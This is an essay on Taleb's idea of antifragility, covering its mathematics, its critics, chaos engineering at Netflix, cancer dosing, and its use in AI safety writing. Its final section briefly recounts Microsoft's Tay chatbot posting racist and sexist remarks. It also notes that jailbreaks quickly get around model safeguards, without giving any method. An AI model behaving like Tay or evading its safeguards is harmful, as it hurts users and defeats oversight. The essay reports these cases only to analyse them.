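# Antifragility: Taleb's Idea of Gaining from Disorder and Its Use in AI Safety and Governance

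## What does antifragile mean, and where did the idea come from?

Antifragility is the property of gaining from shocks, errors and variation. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an options trader who became a professor of risk engineering at New York University, coined the word and developed the idea in his book *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder* (2012). He complained that the main language families have plenty of words for things that withstand stress but no simple word for things that improve under it. The term has since spread into engineering, transport planning, software and AI safety, and some writers now use it more loosely to mean learning from past failures or having an error rate that falls over time. Taleb's sense is narrower and based on a mathematical idea, that an antifragile thing gains more from variation than it loses over some range of shocks.

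Taleb (2011) introduced the idea in *Antifragility*, a short essay for the website Edge, by describing the opposite of a box of wine glasses stamped "handle with care". His opposite is a box marked "please mishandle", whose contents improve with rough treatment, whereas most people describe a box that survives any treatment. Taleb also uses Greek myths to illustrate the difference between fragile, robust and antifragile things. Damocles is fragile because he dines under a sword hanging by a single horsehair, so any disturbance can only hurt him. The Phoenix is robust because it burns and rises from its ashes as the same bird. The Hydra is antifragile because it grows two heads for each one cut off.

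The Phoenix is a slightly awkward example of robustness. Shocks barely affect a robust thing, such as a rock, but the Phoenix burns to ash and comes back, which is closer to resilience. Taleb often treats robustness and resilience as the same, which hardly matters for his purpose because neither leaves a thing better than it began. In his online summary of *Antifragile*, he writes that "the resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." Verraes (2013), in an essay also titled *Antifragile*, instead sorts things by their best and worst cases. A fragile thing is at best unchanged by a shock and at worst broken, while an antifragile thing is at worst unchanged and at best improved. This is too generous to antifragile things, since shocks can also harm them, as when a weightlifter tears a muscle.

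### From black swans to response curves

The idea grew out of *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb's book on rare, high-impact events that most people did not foresee. Much of the book depends on the difference between quantities like weight, where one person barely changes a large group's total, and quantities like wealth, where one person can account for almost all of it. If the heaviest person anyone can find joins a group of a thousand, and weighs three times the average, that person makes up about 0.3% of the new total. Taleb gave this figure in an interview with Ferriss, in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*. (The book's figure, quoted in *Taleb's Concepts of Mediocristan and Extremistan*, is about half a percent, which is loose rounding.) For wealth, Taleb used the example of Bill Gates joining the group with a fortune of $80 billion. He put Gates's share of the group's wealth at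 99.9%, which holds even if the other thousand people own $80,000 each.

Unlike body weight, wealth has a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Taleb calls the world of fat-tailed quantities Extremistan and the world of quantities like body weight Mediocristan, and he puts most social and economic quantities in Extremistan. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) gives a more extreme example, a portfolio of derivatives tied to British interest rates. Close to 99% of its variation between 1988 and 2008 came from the day the European Monetary System collapsed.

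Fat tails make prediction unreliable because the rarest events leave the poorest records, and in Extremistan those events matter most. Taleb estimates that an observer needs about 3,000 days of records to judge whether something happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days or more, about forty years, for something that happens once in 5,000 days. He usually illustrates the problem with a turkey that a farmer feeds for a thousand days. Each day adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, until the farmer kills it on day 1,001.

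Calculating the odds from theory does not help much either. The technical appendix to the 2012 book, *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, considers an event three standard deviations out on a bell curve, which should happen about once in 740 observations. If the true standard deviation is 5% higher than the estimate, the event is about 60% more likely. If it is 5% lower, the event is about 40% less likely. Averaging the two cases makes the event some 10% more likely than the original estimate implies. (The appendix gives 20%, apparently because Taleb did not halve the difference.) Six standard deviations out, the same 5% error can make the event more than five times as likely.

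Taleb then stopped trying to estimate the event and looked instead at what it would hit. Nobody knows when the next large earthquake will come, but an engineer can often tell which of two houses it would flatten. Trading had prepared Taleb to think this way. According to Penguin Random House, the book's publisher, he spent twenty-one years taking financial risks for a living, and he worked mainly with options. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Since the holder can profit if the market moves the right way and let the option expire if it doesn't, the option becomes more valuable as the market becomes more volatile. Traders call this sensitivity to volatility "vega", and antifragility is roughly positive vega, extended from contracts to bodies, firms and species.

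### Stones, pebbles and Jensen's inequality

*On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (Taleb, 2012) retells a rabbinical story about a king who swears in anger to crush his son with a large stone. He regrets the oath but, as king, cannot break it, so an adviser suggests cutting the stone into pebbles and pelting the boy with those. The pebbles weigh as much as the stone but do far less harm, because a ten-pound stone does more than twice the damage of a five-pound one. Similarly, crashing a car into a wall once at fifty miles an hour is worse than crashing it ten times at five.

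This kind of response is concave, meaning that it bends downward on a graph with good outcomes at the top, while a convex response bends upward. (If harm is at the top instead, the concave curve becomes convex, and Taleb's drafts are not always consistent about the direction.) His usual example of a convex response is weight training. Lifting a hundred pounds once builds more strength than lifting fifty pounds twice, and much more than lifting one pound a hundred times.

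Taleb argues that fragile things respond in this lopsided way because anything harmed in proportion to the size of each shock would already have been destroyed by small ones. The earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and a coffee cup takes many small knocks for each serious one. The houses and cups that survive must be nearly immune to small shocks, so most of the danger to them comes from large ones. The argument seems right for things that break, but it does not cover things that wear out steadily, like a tyre, which Taleb would presumably not call fragile.

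Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, describes how the bend in a curve affects averages. If f is convex, the average of f(x) is at least as large as f of the average x, and if f is concave, it is at most as large. Squaring, for example, is convex. The average roll of a die is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25, but the average of the six squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36) is about 15.17. The extra 2.92 comes entirely from the variation in the rolls. For the concave case, Taleb gives the example of a grandmother who spends one hour at 0°F and another at 140°F. She would probably die, even though the average temperature is a pleasant 70°F.

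The same thing can happen to a budget. The appendix and *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), a paper by Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady, both give an example with invented numbers. A government expects unemployment to average 9% over three years, and its model therefore predicts a deficit of 200 billion. But unemployment typically varies by about a percentage point over such a period.

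| Unemployment | Deficit | Change from the 9% case |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75 billion | 125 billion better |
| 9% | 200 billion | none |
| 10% | 550 billion | 350 billion worse |

If unemployment is equally likely to be 8% or 10%, it still averages 9%, but the deficit averages (75 + 550)/2 = 312.5 billion. A forecaster who plugs in the average rate underestimates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion. Better unemployment forecasts would shrink this error, but any remaining uncertainty would still raise the expected deficit.

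### The formal definition

In a letter to *Nature* replying to a reviewer, Taleb, in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, defined fragility as "an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor". Taleb and Douady make this exact. Let X be some outcome, say the value of a bank, and pick a central value Ω and a much lower breaking point K. Two quantities then matter:

- s⁻ is the average shortfall below Ω, counting every outcome above Ω as zero. It measures how widely outcomes spread on the bad side.
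- ξ(K, s⁻) is the same average shortfall from Ω, counting only outcomes below K. It measures how much of the damage comes from disasters.

Fragility is the rate at which the second grows as the first grows:

V = ∂ξ / ∂s⁻

A large V means that a little more variation, or a small error in estimating the variation, adds a lot to the expected damage from disasters. If outcomes follow a bell curve and K lies two standard deviations below the centre, a 1% rise in dispersion raises ξ by about 5%. At four standard deviations, it raises ξ by about 18%. The measure depends on K, so one bank can be more fragile than another at one breaking point and less fragile at a lower one.

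In practice nobody observes the full distribution of a bank's value or a cup's condition. What people can often observe is how the thing responds to an outside source of stress, and the main theorem in the paper links the two. Suppose Y = φ(X), where X is the source (unemployment, ground movement) and Y is what happens to the thing (the budget, the house). Then Y is more fragile than X exactly when

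∫ H(x) φ″(x) dx < 0, taken over all x below Ω.

Here φ″ is the second derivative, which is negative wherever the response is concave, and H is a weight that depends on the distribution of X. When K is far enough below the centre (at least 1.585 standard deviations for a bell curve), H is positive throughout the deep left tail and turns negative only nearer the centre. So a response that is concave in the tail and straight elsewhere always makes Y more fragile than its source. Strong curvature near the centre can reverse this result, so the theorem uses the integral and not just the sign of φ″ at one point.

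Antifragility is not simply fragility with the sign reversed. For Taleb and Douady it takes two conditions. The fragility of the left tail must stay under some bound, and over a stated range of gains, from L to H, the outcome must respond to extra dispersion at least as strongly as its source does, after scaling. A thing with a huge upside and an unprotected downside fails the first condition, and they class it as fragile. Their full classification has four types:

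| Type | Losses | Gains | Shape of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Fat tail | Fat tail | Concave for losses, convex for gains |
| Fragile | Fat tail | Thin tail | Concave |
| Robust | Thin tail | Thin tail | Convex for losses, concave for gains |
| Antifragile | Thin tail | Fatter tail than for losses | Convex |

The theorem also yields a cheap test. Take the present level x of some stressor, move it up and down by the same amount d, and compute

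[f(x + d) + f(x − d)]/2 − f(x)

where f is the outcome. A negative result indicates fragility and a positive one a convex response. The budget example gives −312.5 − (−200) = −112.5 billion. Taleb and Douady would apply the same test to banks. If a bank reports its losses for a 15% fall in the stock market, a regulator should ask for the figures at 10% and 20% as well. If the step from 15% to 20% costs more than the step from 15% to 10% saves, the bank has hidden risk further out. They mention Dexia, a bank that ran into distress days after it passed an official stress test. An airport planner could do the same by raising and lowering traffic by 10% and comparing the delays.

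The test is attractive because it needs no probabilities. Taleb and Douady compare it to a faulty ruler, which cannot give a child's height but can show that the child is growing. The test does need f, though, and f is partly a guess for shocks larger than any on record. They concede that the test cannot find a risk the model leaves out altogether. It finds only risks from variables that the modeller included but wrongly held fixed. Taleb's critics dispute, among other things, how much these gaps matter in practice.

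### Where the gain stops, and who pays for it

Taleb attached a limit to the idea from the start. The 2011 essay describes fragility as a concave response "over a certain range of variations", and the formal definition of antifragility also specifies a range, from L to H. Each extra pound on the bar benefits a lifter more than the last, until the muscle fails. Evolution gains from mutation, but a genome that mutated without limit would not last long. A *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten presents the claim in this modest form, that "a little bit of disorder is sometimes good" for things. Fragility can also be limited to small changes, as in Taleb's example of a portfolio that may be slightly concave to small falls in the market but not to very large ones.

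A positive result from the test with a small d shows that a system gains from small shocks, but it is little evidence that the system gains from large ones. Taleb and Douady therefore recommend repeating the test with wider and wider steps. For the same reason, calling a system antifragile means very little without specifying the stressor, the range of shocks and how improvement is measured.

A claim of antifragility also has to specify a level, since a whole can gain because its parts fail. The stock example in the 2012 book is the restaurant trade. Individual restaurants are fragile, and many close within a few years. But the closures remove bad cooking and bad locations, and the survivors and newcomers can learn from them, so diners end up with better food than they would if no restaurant could fail. Taleb and Douady treat natural selection the same way, since a more volatile environment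 eliminates species whose advantage depended on particular conditions. The Astral Codex Ten review qualifies this by noting that animals that evolved under wild temperature swings are not better in general than animals that evolved at a constant 70°F, because each population would outcompete the other in its own environment.

For the whole to gain, the failures have to stay small and separate. A restaurant that closes does not usually bring down the one next door, but a failed bank may bring down others. Taleb's best case for keeping failures small comes from banking. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up enormous hidden positions. By Taleb's account, the bank sold about $70 billion of stocks in a hurry and lost close to $6 billion on the sale itself. He argues that ten banks a tenth of the size, each with a proportionally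 smaller fraud, would have lost almost nothing, because the market could absorb a $7 billion sale without a panic. This holds only if the ten frauds come to light independently and at different times. If one discovery set off the others, the market would again have to absorb about $70 billion of sales at once.

### Taleb's advice

Most of Taleb's practical advice consists of ways to make a response curve more convex. The most literal is the barbell, a portfolio that combines very safe assets with small, very risky bets and holds nothing in between. With 80% in something as safe as cash, losses on the rest can't take the total below 80%. If the other 20% is split into twenty equal bets, and nineteen fail completely while the last returns fifty times its stake, the portfolio ends at 130% of its starting value. Moderately risky assets might offer the same average return, but then the worst case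 depends on someone's estimate of the risk, which is the number Taleb trusts least. The safe part has to be large, because no later gain can make up for ruin, and it has to be truly safe. Taleb and Douady make the same point about an insured house, which is robust only if the insurer can pay.

Optionality means being able to keep good results and drop bad ones. Taleb (2012), in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, gives the example of a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it is an improvement. If x is the change in taste, the cook's payoff is max(x, 0). When x is +1 or −1 with equal chance, it averages zero but the payoff averages 0.5. When x is +10 or −10, the payoff averages 5. The cook therefore benefits from more uncertainty, and needs no theory of flavour to do so. Taleb thinks much of technology and medicine progressed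 like this, and cites the hundreds of trials in which Gerhard Domagk tested dyes to find the first antimicrobial drugs. For research funding he recommends many cheap trials over a few expensive ones, since one trial in a thousand may bring half the total benefit and nobody knows in advance which. He also recommends frequent chances to change course, because five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option.

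Taleb is explicit that all of this depends on the losses from a failed trial being small compared with the gains from a successful one. Trial and error is not always good, since errors also crash planes and bring down buildings.

Taleb also advises removing harms before adding remedies. He calls this rule *via negativa*, after the theological tradition of describing God by what God is not. A doctor who follows it would remove something from a patient's diet before prescribing a pill. A new treatment for a mild complaint often has a small, visible benefit and may have large side effects that show up late, and this asymmetry makes it a concave bet. Removing a known irritant carries less of that risk.

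The last piece of advice, "skin in the game", is about who bears the losses. An executive whose bonus rises with profits, but who pays nothing back after a loss, holds a free option at the shareholders' expense, and his payoff is convex because theirs is concave. Taleb's favourite example is Robert Rubin, who by Taleb's account collected about $100 million from Citigroup over ten years and kept it when taxpayers rescued the bank in 2008. Taleb thinks people who take risks should bear some of the losses, partly because they will then be more careful about rare disasters and partly because it is fair. He ends his summary of the book with a commandment against becoming antifragile by making other people fragile.

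## How well does the idea stand up to its critics and to engineering tests?

The best-known argument over *Antifragile* took place in *Nature*, where Michael Shermer, an American writer on science and scepticism, reviewed the book in *Creative Resilience* (2012). He suggested that Taleb's examples owed a lot to hindsight. Taleb had argued that size hurts animals and companies in hard times, citing mammoths and failed mergers. Shermer countered with boa constrictors, Apple and Google, which were all doing well. In a longer version of the review, *Not Fooled by Randomness* (2012), he quoted Taleb's list of large animals that tend to go extinct quickly, which names elephants and boa constrictors, both still alive, along with mammoths. Shermer also complained that the book has no checklist for companies or countries that want to prepare for black swans.

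Taleb replied that Shermer had mischaracterised the idea, because the link between fragility, convexity and disorder is mathematical and does not come from data. As for the checklist, he counted about fifty rules of thumb in the book. In his *Letter to the Editor of the Guardian Book Review Section*, he similarly said that David Runciman, who had reviewed the book for the newspaper, had missed the central idea, and he counted 607 references to convexity and related concepts.

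Taleb is right about Jensen's inequality, but the theorem does not settle his dispute with Shermer. If a response is convex over some range, variation within that range raises the average outcome. Only evidence about companies can show whether their response to hard times is convex. Taleb's simplest examples also depend on evidence rather than on the theorem. In *To Stewart Brand*, an open letter, Taleb (2013) wrote that a fall of ten metres injures him more than ten times as much as a fall of one metre. Ignoring air resistance, the longer fall delivers exactly ten times the energy, so the extra harm comes from the way bones and organs break, which people know from experience. The evidence about falls is overwhelming. Settling the question of company size would require failure rates for large and small firms, and neither Taleb's examples of mergers nor Shermer's examples of Apple and Google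 can replace those.

### Can a claim of antifragility be wrong?

A claim of antifragility can be proved wrong if someone specifies the stressor, the range and the outcome before seeing the results. *Working with Convex Responses* (2023), a paper on cancer treatment by Taleb and the mathematical oncologist Jeffrey West, cites a good example. Researchers treated mice with lung cancer either daily or weekly, with the same total dose of the same kind of drug. The weekly schedule reduced the tumours more. If the daily schedule had done as well or better, it would have counted against a convex response for that drug over that range.

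No such test is possible when a writer applies the label "antifragile" to something that has already survived. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. Suppose 1,024 identical firms share a market equally, and each year a crisis destroys half of them at random while the survivors divide up the lost customers. After ten years one firm is left, with 1,024 times its original market share. Its share doubled after every crisis, so anyone who studied only that firm would conclude that it was antifragile. But before each crisis every surviving firm had an equal chance of doubling its share or being ruined, so its average expected gain was zero, and the last firm survived by luck.

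Taleb warned about this bias in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), but some of his own examples invite it. In 2012 he compared Lebanon with Syria. The two had been about equally rich a century earlier, but Lebanon was by then three to six times richer despite a long civil war, and Taleb credited Lebanon's more benign state for the difference. By the time of the Astral Codex Ten *Book Review*, Lebanon's economy was collapsing. Syria had also been through a civil war, so the comparison may still favour Lebanon. Because the comparison includes no threshold for Lebanon's decline, it is hard to tell what would count against the claim.

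The same reviewer objects that Taleb calls Spartan foot soldiers antifragile and bloggers fragile without any argument. A single break in the ranks could doom the soldiers, while the reviewer's own readership rose sharply in every recent crisis. Either classification could be right for some stressor and some measure of success, so neither can be checked until the stressor and the measure are specified.

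Taleb's view of war is harder to test. Shermer cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined slowly for centuries and that no black swan has more than slightly disrupted the trend. Taleb thinks that small wars work like controlled burns in a forest, and that alliances which prevent them make a giant war more likely. Neither a long peace nor a world war would therefore count against his view. A historian could in principle check whether periods with few small wars tend to end in larger ones. But, as Taleb himself argues about fat tails, very large wars are so rare that the record offers little support for either his view or Pinker's.

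### Small shocks and large ones

In his letter to *Nature*, Taleb also claims that measuring fragility requires no history and no forecasts of rare events. He is right about timing, since an engineer can compare the fragility of two houses without knowing when the next earthquake will come. But the engineer must know what a large earthquake would do to them, and can't learn that by watching small tremors. Measuring fragility therefore still requires a forecast of the event's effect, though this is often easier than forecasting the event itself.

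A made-up example shows how badly small tests can mislead. Suppose a system gains x² from a shock of size x, up to x = 10, and loses 1,000 from any larger shock. Around x = 6, the test that Taleb and Douady propose gives +1, +4, +9 and +16 for steps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 up and down, so the case for antifragility seems to get stronger with each step. But a step of 5 reaches x = 11, where the system breaks, and the result is −535.5. Nobody can test a country to the breaking point, so that result has to come from a model or from similar systems that have already broken.

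Real curves can also be convex in one range and concave in another. Taleb and West use a standard S-shaped curve for the effect of a drug, measured from 0 to 100. In their example, two doses of 8 have an effect of 9.7 each, while a dose of 7 and a dose of 9 average 14.3. Above a dose of about 9.8 the curve is concave, and equal doses work better: two doses of 12 have an effect of 86.1 each, while an 11 and a 13 average 82.7. When a tumour mixes drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, the combined curve can switch between convex and concave several times. Taleb and West also observe that any fairly smooth response with a floor starts out convex, and that any with a ceiling becomes concave as it approaches the ceiling. Almost everything with limits is therefore antifragile somewhere on its curve, so the label is a poor way to classify a thing as a whole.

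### Who pays when the option pays out?

In the harshest academic critique, *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012), Kovalenko and Sornette, who worked on risk at ETH Zurich, concluded that antifragility does not exist. They argue that Taleb's model case is a put option, an option to sell, which gains value when the market falls. The holder profits from a crash only if the option's seller can pay. Before 2008, many banks bought credit default swaps, which work much like put options on debt, from the insurer AIG. AIG had sold so many that it could not cover the losses when the American housing market fell, and it needed a government rescue.

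Kovalenko and Sornette's other financial example is portfolio insurance, which became popular before the crash of October 1987. Large investors wanted more put options than anyone would sell them at a reasonable price, so they imitated the options by selling shares automatically as prices fell. According to Kovalenko and Sornette, more than a third of American institutional investors were doing this by the time of the crash. Their sales pushed prices down, which triggered more sales. The strategy could have protected a fund that used it alone, but each fund's response curve depended on how many others were using it. Jensen's inequality applies to a fixed curve, and response curves in a market often change with what other investors do.

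These cases damage the idea of an antifragile *thing* more than the idea of a convex response. Taleb and West already limit antifragility to one variable and one range of variation. *Antifragile Behavior Change Through Digital Health Behavior Change Interventions* treats it as a relation between a person and a particular challenge, so a student who improves under criticism may still be unable to focus in a long class. Taleb and Douady had warned that an insured house is only as safe as its insurer. But the test for convexity works only if someone first thinks of the right variable, which is often the hard part. A bank that plotted its payoff against house prices alone would have found a convex curve and concluded it was safe, because the curve left out AIG's solvency.

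Kovalenko and Sornette also complain that Taleb's antifragile examples are unproductive, since artisans make less than factories and hunter-gatherers support fewer people than farms. They say that, taken to the extreme, the argument makes a beggar's life desirable, because a beggar has nothing to lose and can only gain from change "if he survives". This is a little unfair, because Taleb's barbell portfolio keeps most wealth in safe assets. But they are right that protection means giving something up. *Optimizing upside variability and antifragility in renewable energy system design* acknowledges that an antifragile design performs worse in the most likely conditions in exchange for security and possible large gains in unusual ones.

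Whether that trade is worth making depends on the odds, which Taleb would rather not estimate. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer describes an option to buy oil at $10 that costs $1. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, the option pays $2 or nothing, and the buyer breaks even on average. If the price can move by 40%, the option pays $4 or nothing, and the buyer gains $1 on average. But a seller who also expects swings of 40% will charge $2, which removes the gain. The reviewer concludes that Taleb's advice works only if people systematically underprice antifragility. Taleb could answer that they do, because they underestimate rare events. That seems plausible for banks before 2008 but much less obvious for choices like how much to exercise.

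### What does the concept add?

The same reviewer asks whether options, evolution and exercise have anything in common beyond the label. All three can have convex responses, but for different reasons. An option's payoff is fixed in its contract, whereas a muscle rebuilds itself after a strain and a species changes because some of its members die. Kovalenko and Sornette think the older idea of adaptation explains the biological cases better. They argue that bones and immune systems developed under constant stress, so it is almost a tautology that they need stress to work well. Astronauts, for example, lose bone and muscle in weightlessness.

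Another older idea is hormesis, the benefit of a small dose of something that is harmful in large doses. It is mathematically different from antifragility, though people often treat the two as the same. Something can benefit from a stressor and still be fragile to variation in its dose. Suppose the benefit of a dose x is x(10 − x). This is hormesis, since a dose of 5 gives a benefit of 25 and no dose gives none. But doses of 4 and 6 give 24 each, so varying the dose around 5 reduces the average benefit. The same happens around the peak of any smooth curve like this one, because the curve is concave there.

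Scientists had also studied gains from noise long before 2012. *Stocks and cryptocurrencies*, which proposes a measure of antifragility for financial markets, mentions stochastic resonance, in which noise lifts a weak signal above a detector's threshold. It also mentions simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some worse solutions at random to avoid getting stuck. Option traders already had precise measures of convexity.

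Taleb mainly added a way to ask, across many fields, whether a fixed total amount of stress is better spread evenly or unevenly. The question is useful because specialists often ask only about the total. Taleb and West point out that cancer researchers have concentrated on raising the cumulative dose or shortening the time between doses, and have made little use of deliberate variation.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, compared antifragility with standard risk management in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications for the Practice of Risk Analysis* (2015). He concluded that the concept makes an important contribution by focusing on how risk and performance change over time, and on the need for some variation and risk now to achieve high performance later. A list of possible accidents and their probabilities can easily miss this because it describes a system at one moment.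 However, Aven's version is closer to learning than to convexity. An organisation can improve after every small failure without gaining more from large failures than from small ones.

In *Beyond resilience*, the risk consultant Hillson (2023) thought antifragility might be valuable to organisations, but he found little progress in putting it into practice in the decade after Taleb's book. Software engineering is probably the best place to look for exceptions.

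### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Chaos engineering means deliberately breaking parts of a running computer system to see whether the rest keeps working. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe in *Chaos Engineering* how the practice developed at Netflix, where they worked. It began with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down machines that are serving customers. It runs only during working hours, so that engineers can respond if something goes wrong. Engineers who know that any machine may be shut down have a strong reason to write software that can do without it. Netflix later added Chaos Kong, a monthly exercise in which engineers simulate the failure of an entire Amazon data region and redirect its traffic elsewhere.

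Netflix does this with real customers because backup code rarely runs in normal conditions, so nobody knows whether it works. Basiri and colleagues cite a study that found that 92% of catastrophic system failures came from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. They also think that no test copy of Netflix could reproduce all the ways its services interact.

Later experiments were more careful than Chaos Monkey. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, give the example of the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The engineers predict that viewers can still watch videos if it fails. To test this, an automated platform does the following:

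1. It sets up two small copies of the group of servers that calls the bookmark service. Each copy has two servers, compared with 180 in the original.
2. It randomly assigns 1% of users to a control group and another 1% to an experimental group, and sends each group to its own copy.
3. It makes every call to the bookmark service fail for the experimental group.
4. It counts successful and failed video starts in both groups, with updates every second, and stops early if the experimental group suffers too much.
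5. It compares the two groups statistically at the end.

Experiments run only from nine to five on weekdays, and together they can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. These limits replace one large shock with many small ones, as the pebbles do in Taleb's story.

The experiments measure robustness, though, not antifragility. Viewers in the experimental group are expected to do at best about as well as the control group, and worse if the test exposes a weakness. Any gain comes afterwards, when engineers fix the weakness, and the comparison between the two groups does not measure that gain. The main evidence of success in the 2017 paper is that, because of Chaos Monkey, all Netflix engineers now routinely design their services to handle the loss of a machine. This change has probably prevented outages, but estimating how many would require comparing outage rates with and without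 the programme.

In *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014), the software researcher Martin Monperrus argued that traditional fault tolerance is mostly not antifragile, because a program that handles every error in the same way is no better afterwards. He counted a program as antifragile if its fault tolerance adapts after each error or if it repairs its own bugs while running. He also included deliberate fault injection in live systems, and suggested that development processes that improve through errors would produce better antifragile software. Adaptive fault tolerance and self-repair change the program itself, while with fault injection it is usually people who learn. None of the three requires a convex response. A program that fixes each bug it encounters improves with experience, but a single severe bug could still destroy its data.

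### Networks and tumours

Some researchers have tried to measure antifragility in systems that nobody engineered. Some use random Boolean networks, which biologists use as simple models of how genes switch each other on and off. Each node is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from the states of other nodes. *Temporal, Structural, and Functional Heterogeneities Extend Criticality and Antifragility in Random Boolean Networks* defines antifragility as the size of a disturbance multiplied by the gain in the network's complexity. Complexity here is roughly a balance between frozen and random behaviour. The researchers disturb a network by flipping a few randomly chosen nodes at regular intervals, for example 5 nodes out of 100 every 10 steps.

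An earlier version of this measure classifies the network that controls cell division in thale cress, a small flowering plant, as antifragile. The network itself gains from disturbance without learning, since its rules never change. But the measure compares disturbance with no disturbance, so it is closer to a test for hormesis than to Taleb's test. It also counts more complexity as good for the network, though a cell might need something else.

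Taleb and West's work on cancer is closer to the original definition. If a tumour starts with n₀ cells and grows at a rate γ(x) that depends on the dose x, then after two doses, each acting for half of a period T, its size is

n₀ · exp([γ(x₁) + γ(x₂)] · T/2)

An even schedule uses the dose x twice, and an uneven one uses x + λ and then x − λ. The uneven schedule leaves fewer cells exactly when

[γ(x + λ) + γ(x − λ)]/2 < γ(x)

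This means the larger dose must slow the tumour's growth by more than the smaller dose lets it speed up. The paper presents a framework and reports no new experiments, but it gives doctors something they can measure before choosing a schedule.

Taleb and West call the tumour cells antifragile when this condition holds. The word is odd here, because the cells die faster and the patient gains from the doctor's well-chosen schedule. A tumour can itself gain from treatment when a drug kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. In a trial of adaptive therapy for advanced prostate cancer, doctors therefore adjust the treatment to the tumour's response and keep some sensitive cells alive to hold back the resistant ones.

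## What would it take for an AI system to gain from failure?

Writers on AI safety usually call a system antifragile if it learns from its mistakes. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists antifragility among eight principles for designing safe systems, and defines it as learning from past failures so that new ones become less likely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave an earlier list of seven principles, which included loose coupling but not antifragility. Loose coupling means connecting the parts of a system so that a failure in one does not quickly spread to the rest. The textbook drops it and adds antifragility and negative feedback. This exchange is odd from Taleb's point of view, because his examples of gain depend on keeping failures small and separate.

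The textbook's examples include muscles, immune systems and teams that examine what went wrong. *Safe Design Principles*, the matching section of the book's website, adds an organisation that changes its structure and processes after investigating an industrial accident. For AI, Hendrycks suggests letting systems keep learning while people use them. A system could then detect that something in its surroundings had led to a bad decision and avoid repeating the mistake.

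He also warns that a system that keeps adapting may develop behaviour nobody intended and become harder to control. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to improve through its conversations and released on Twitter in 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, some of which it seemed to have generated itself, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours.

Tay adapted quickly, but nothing in the process reliably separated good lessons from bad ones. An offensive joke that gets a lot of replies is harder to recognise as a failure than a crash is, at least for a system that learns from replies. To gain from a failure, a system has to survive it, and then it or its developers have to recognise the failure and make a change that helps next time without making something else worse.

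Like Aven's version of the idea, this is closer to learning than to convexity. An option gains from large price swings without learning anything, and a team may learn from every small failure but still be destroyed by a large one. *Beyond Resilience: Antifragility in Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2026) therefore requires both learning and convexity. Under its definition, variation in attacks of limited size must raise a system's average performance, and the system must also perform better against the same attack after adapting than it did before. An option fails the second requirement because it doesn't adapt, and the team may well fail the first.

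### Regret that falls over time

Jin and Lee (2025) use "antifragility" in another sense, to mean that error shrinks over time. Their position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, criticises developers who treat safety as a single check before release. They point out that new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) often appear within days of an update to those safeguards.

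Their argument compares two versions of the world. The true environment has certain states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The perceived environment has the same states and actions, but its probabilities and rewards are what a developer or a research community believes them to be. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the policy that looks best in the perceived environment may do badly in the true one. Jin and Lee call the difference the robustness gap:

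Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†)

Here π\* is the policy that is really best, π† is the one that looks best, and V is a policy's average result in the true environment.

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system with a safeguard that costs 15, or without it at a 1% risk of a failure that costs 10,000. Going without the safeguard costs 100 on average. If the company believes the failure is impossible, it will skip the safeguard to save 15, and the robustness gap is 100 − 15 = 85.

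Jin and Lee also prove a lower bound on the gap, which depends on three quantities:

- c is the least by which the company misjudges the policy it chooses.
- δ is the most by which that policy looks better than the truly best one.
- ε is the most by which the company misjudges the truly best policy.

The gap is then at least c − (δ + ε), provided this is positive. In the example, c is 100, δ is 15 and ε is 0, so the bound is 85, which equals the true gap. If ε were 5 instead, the bound would fall to 80. So the company has to correct its beliefs about the failure. More training on familiar data won't help if the data contain no such failure and the company still treats it as impossible.

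Jin and Lee describe this correction with two loops. In the fast loop, developers improve their policy for the world as they currently understand it, for instance by training a model against known attacks. In the slow loop, they change that understanding when a new attack or accident proves it wrong. If Δ(t) is the average gap during period t, the average regret over T periods is

R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)] / T

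A system is antifragile in their sense if R(T) falls as T grows, and fragile if it rises. Gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4 in successive years give average regrets of 10, 9, 8 and 7, so that system would count as antifragile. (For the fast loop, the paper requires only that the average gap grow more slowly than the number of steps. Any bounded average does that, so the condition should presumably say that the average gap approaches zero.)

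### Are catastrophes inevitable?

Jin and Lee's theorem does not support their claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. It states that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, someone can construct a set of misperceptions that makes a disastrous policy look best. It does not show that any developer has such misperceptions. The theorem also needs to exclude environments in which every outcome is equally good, because no policy there can be worse than another.

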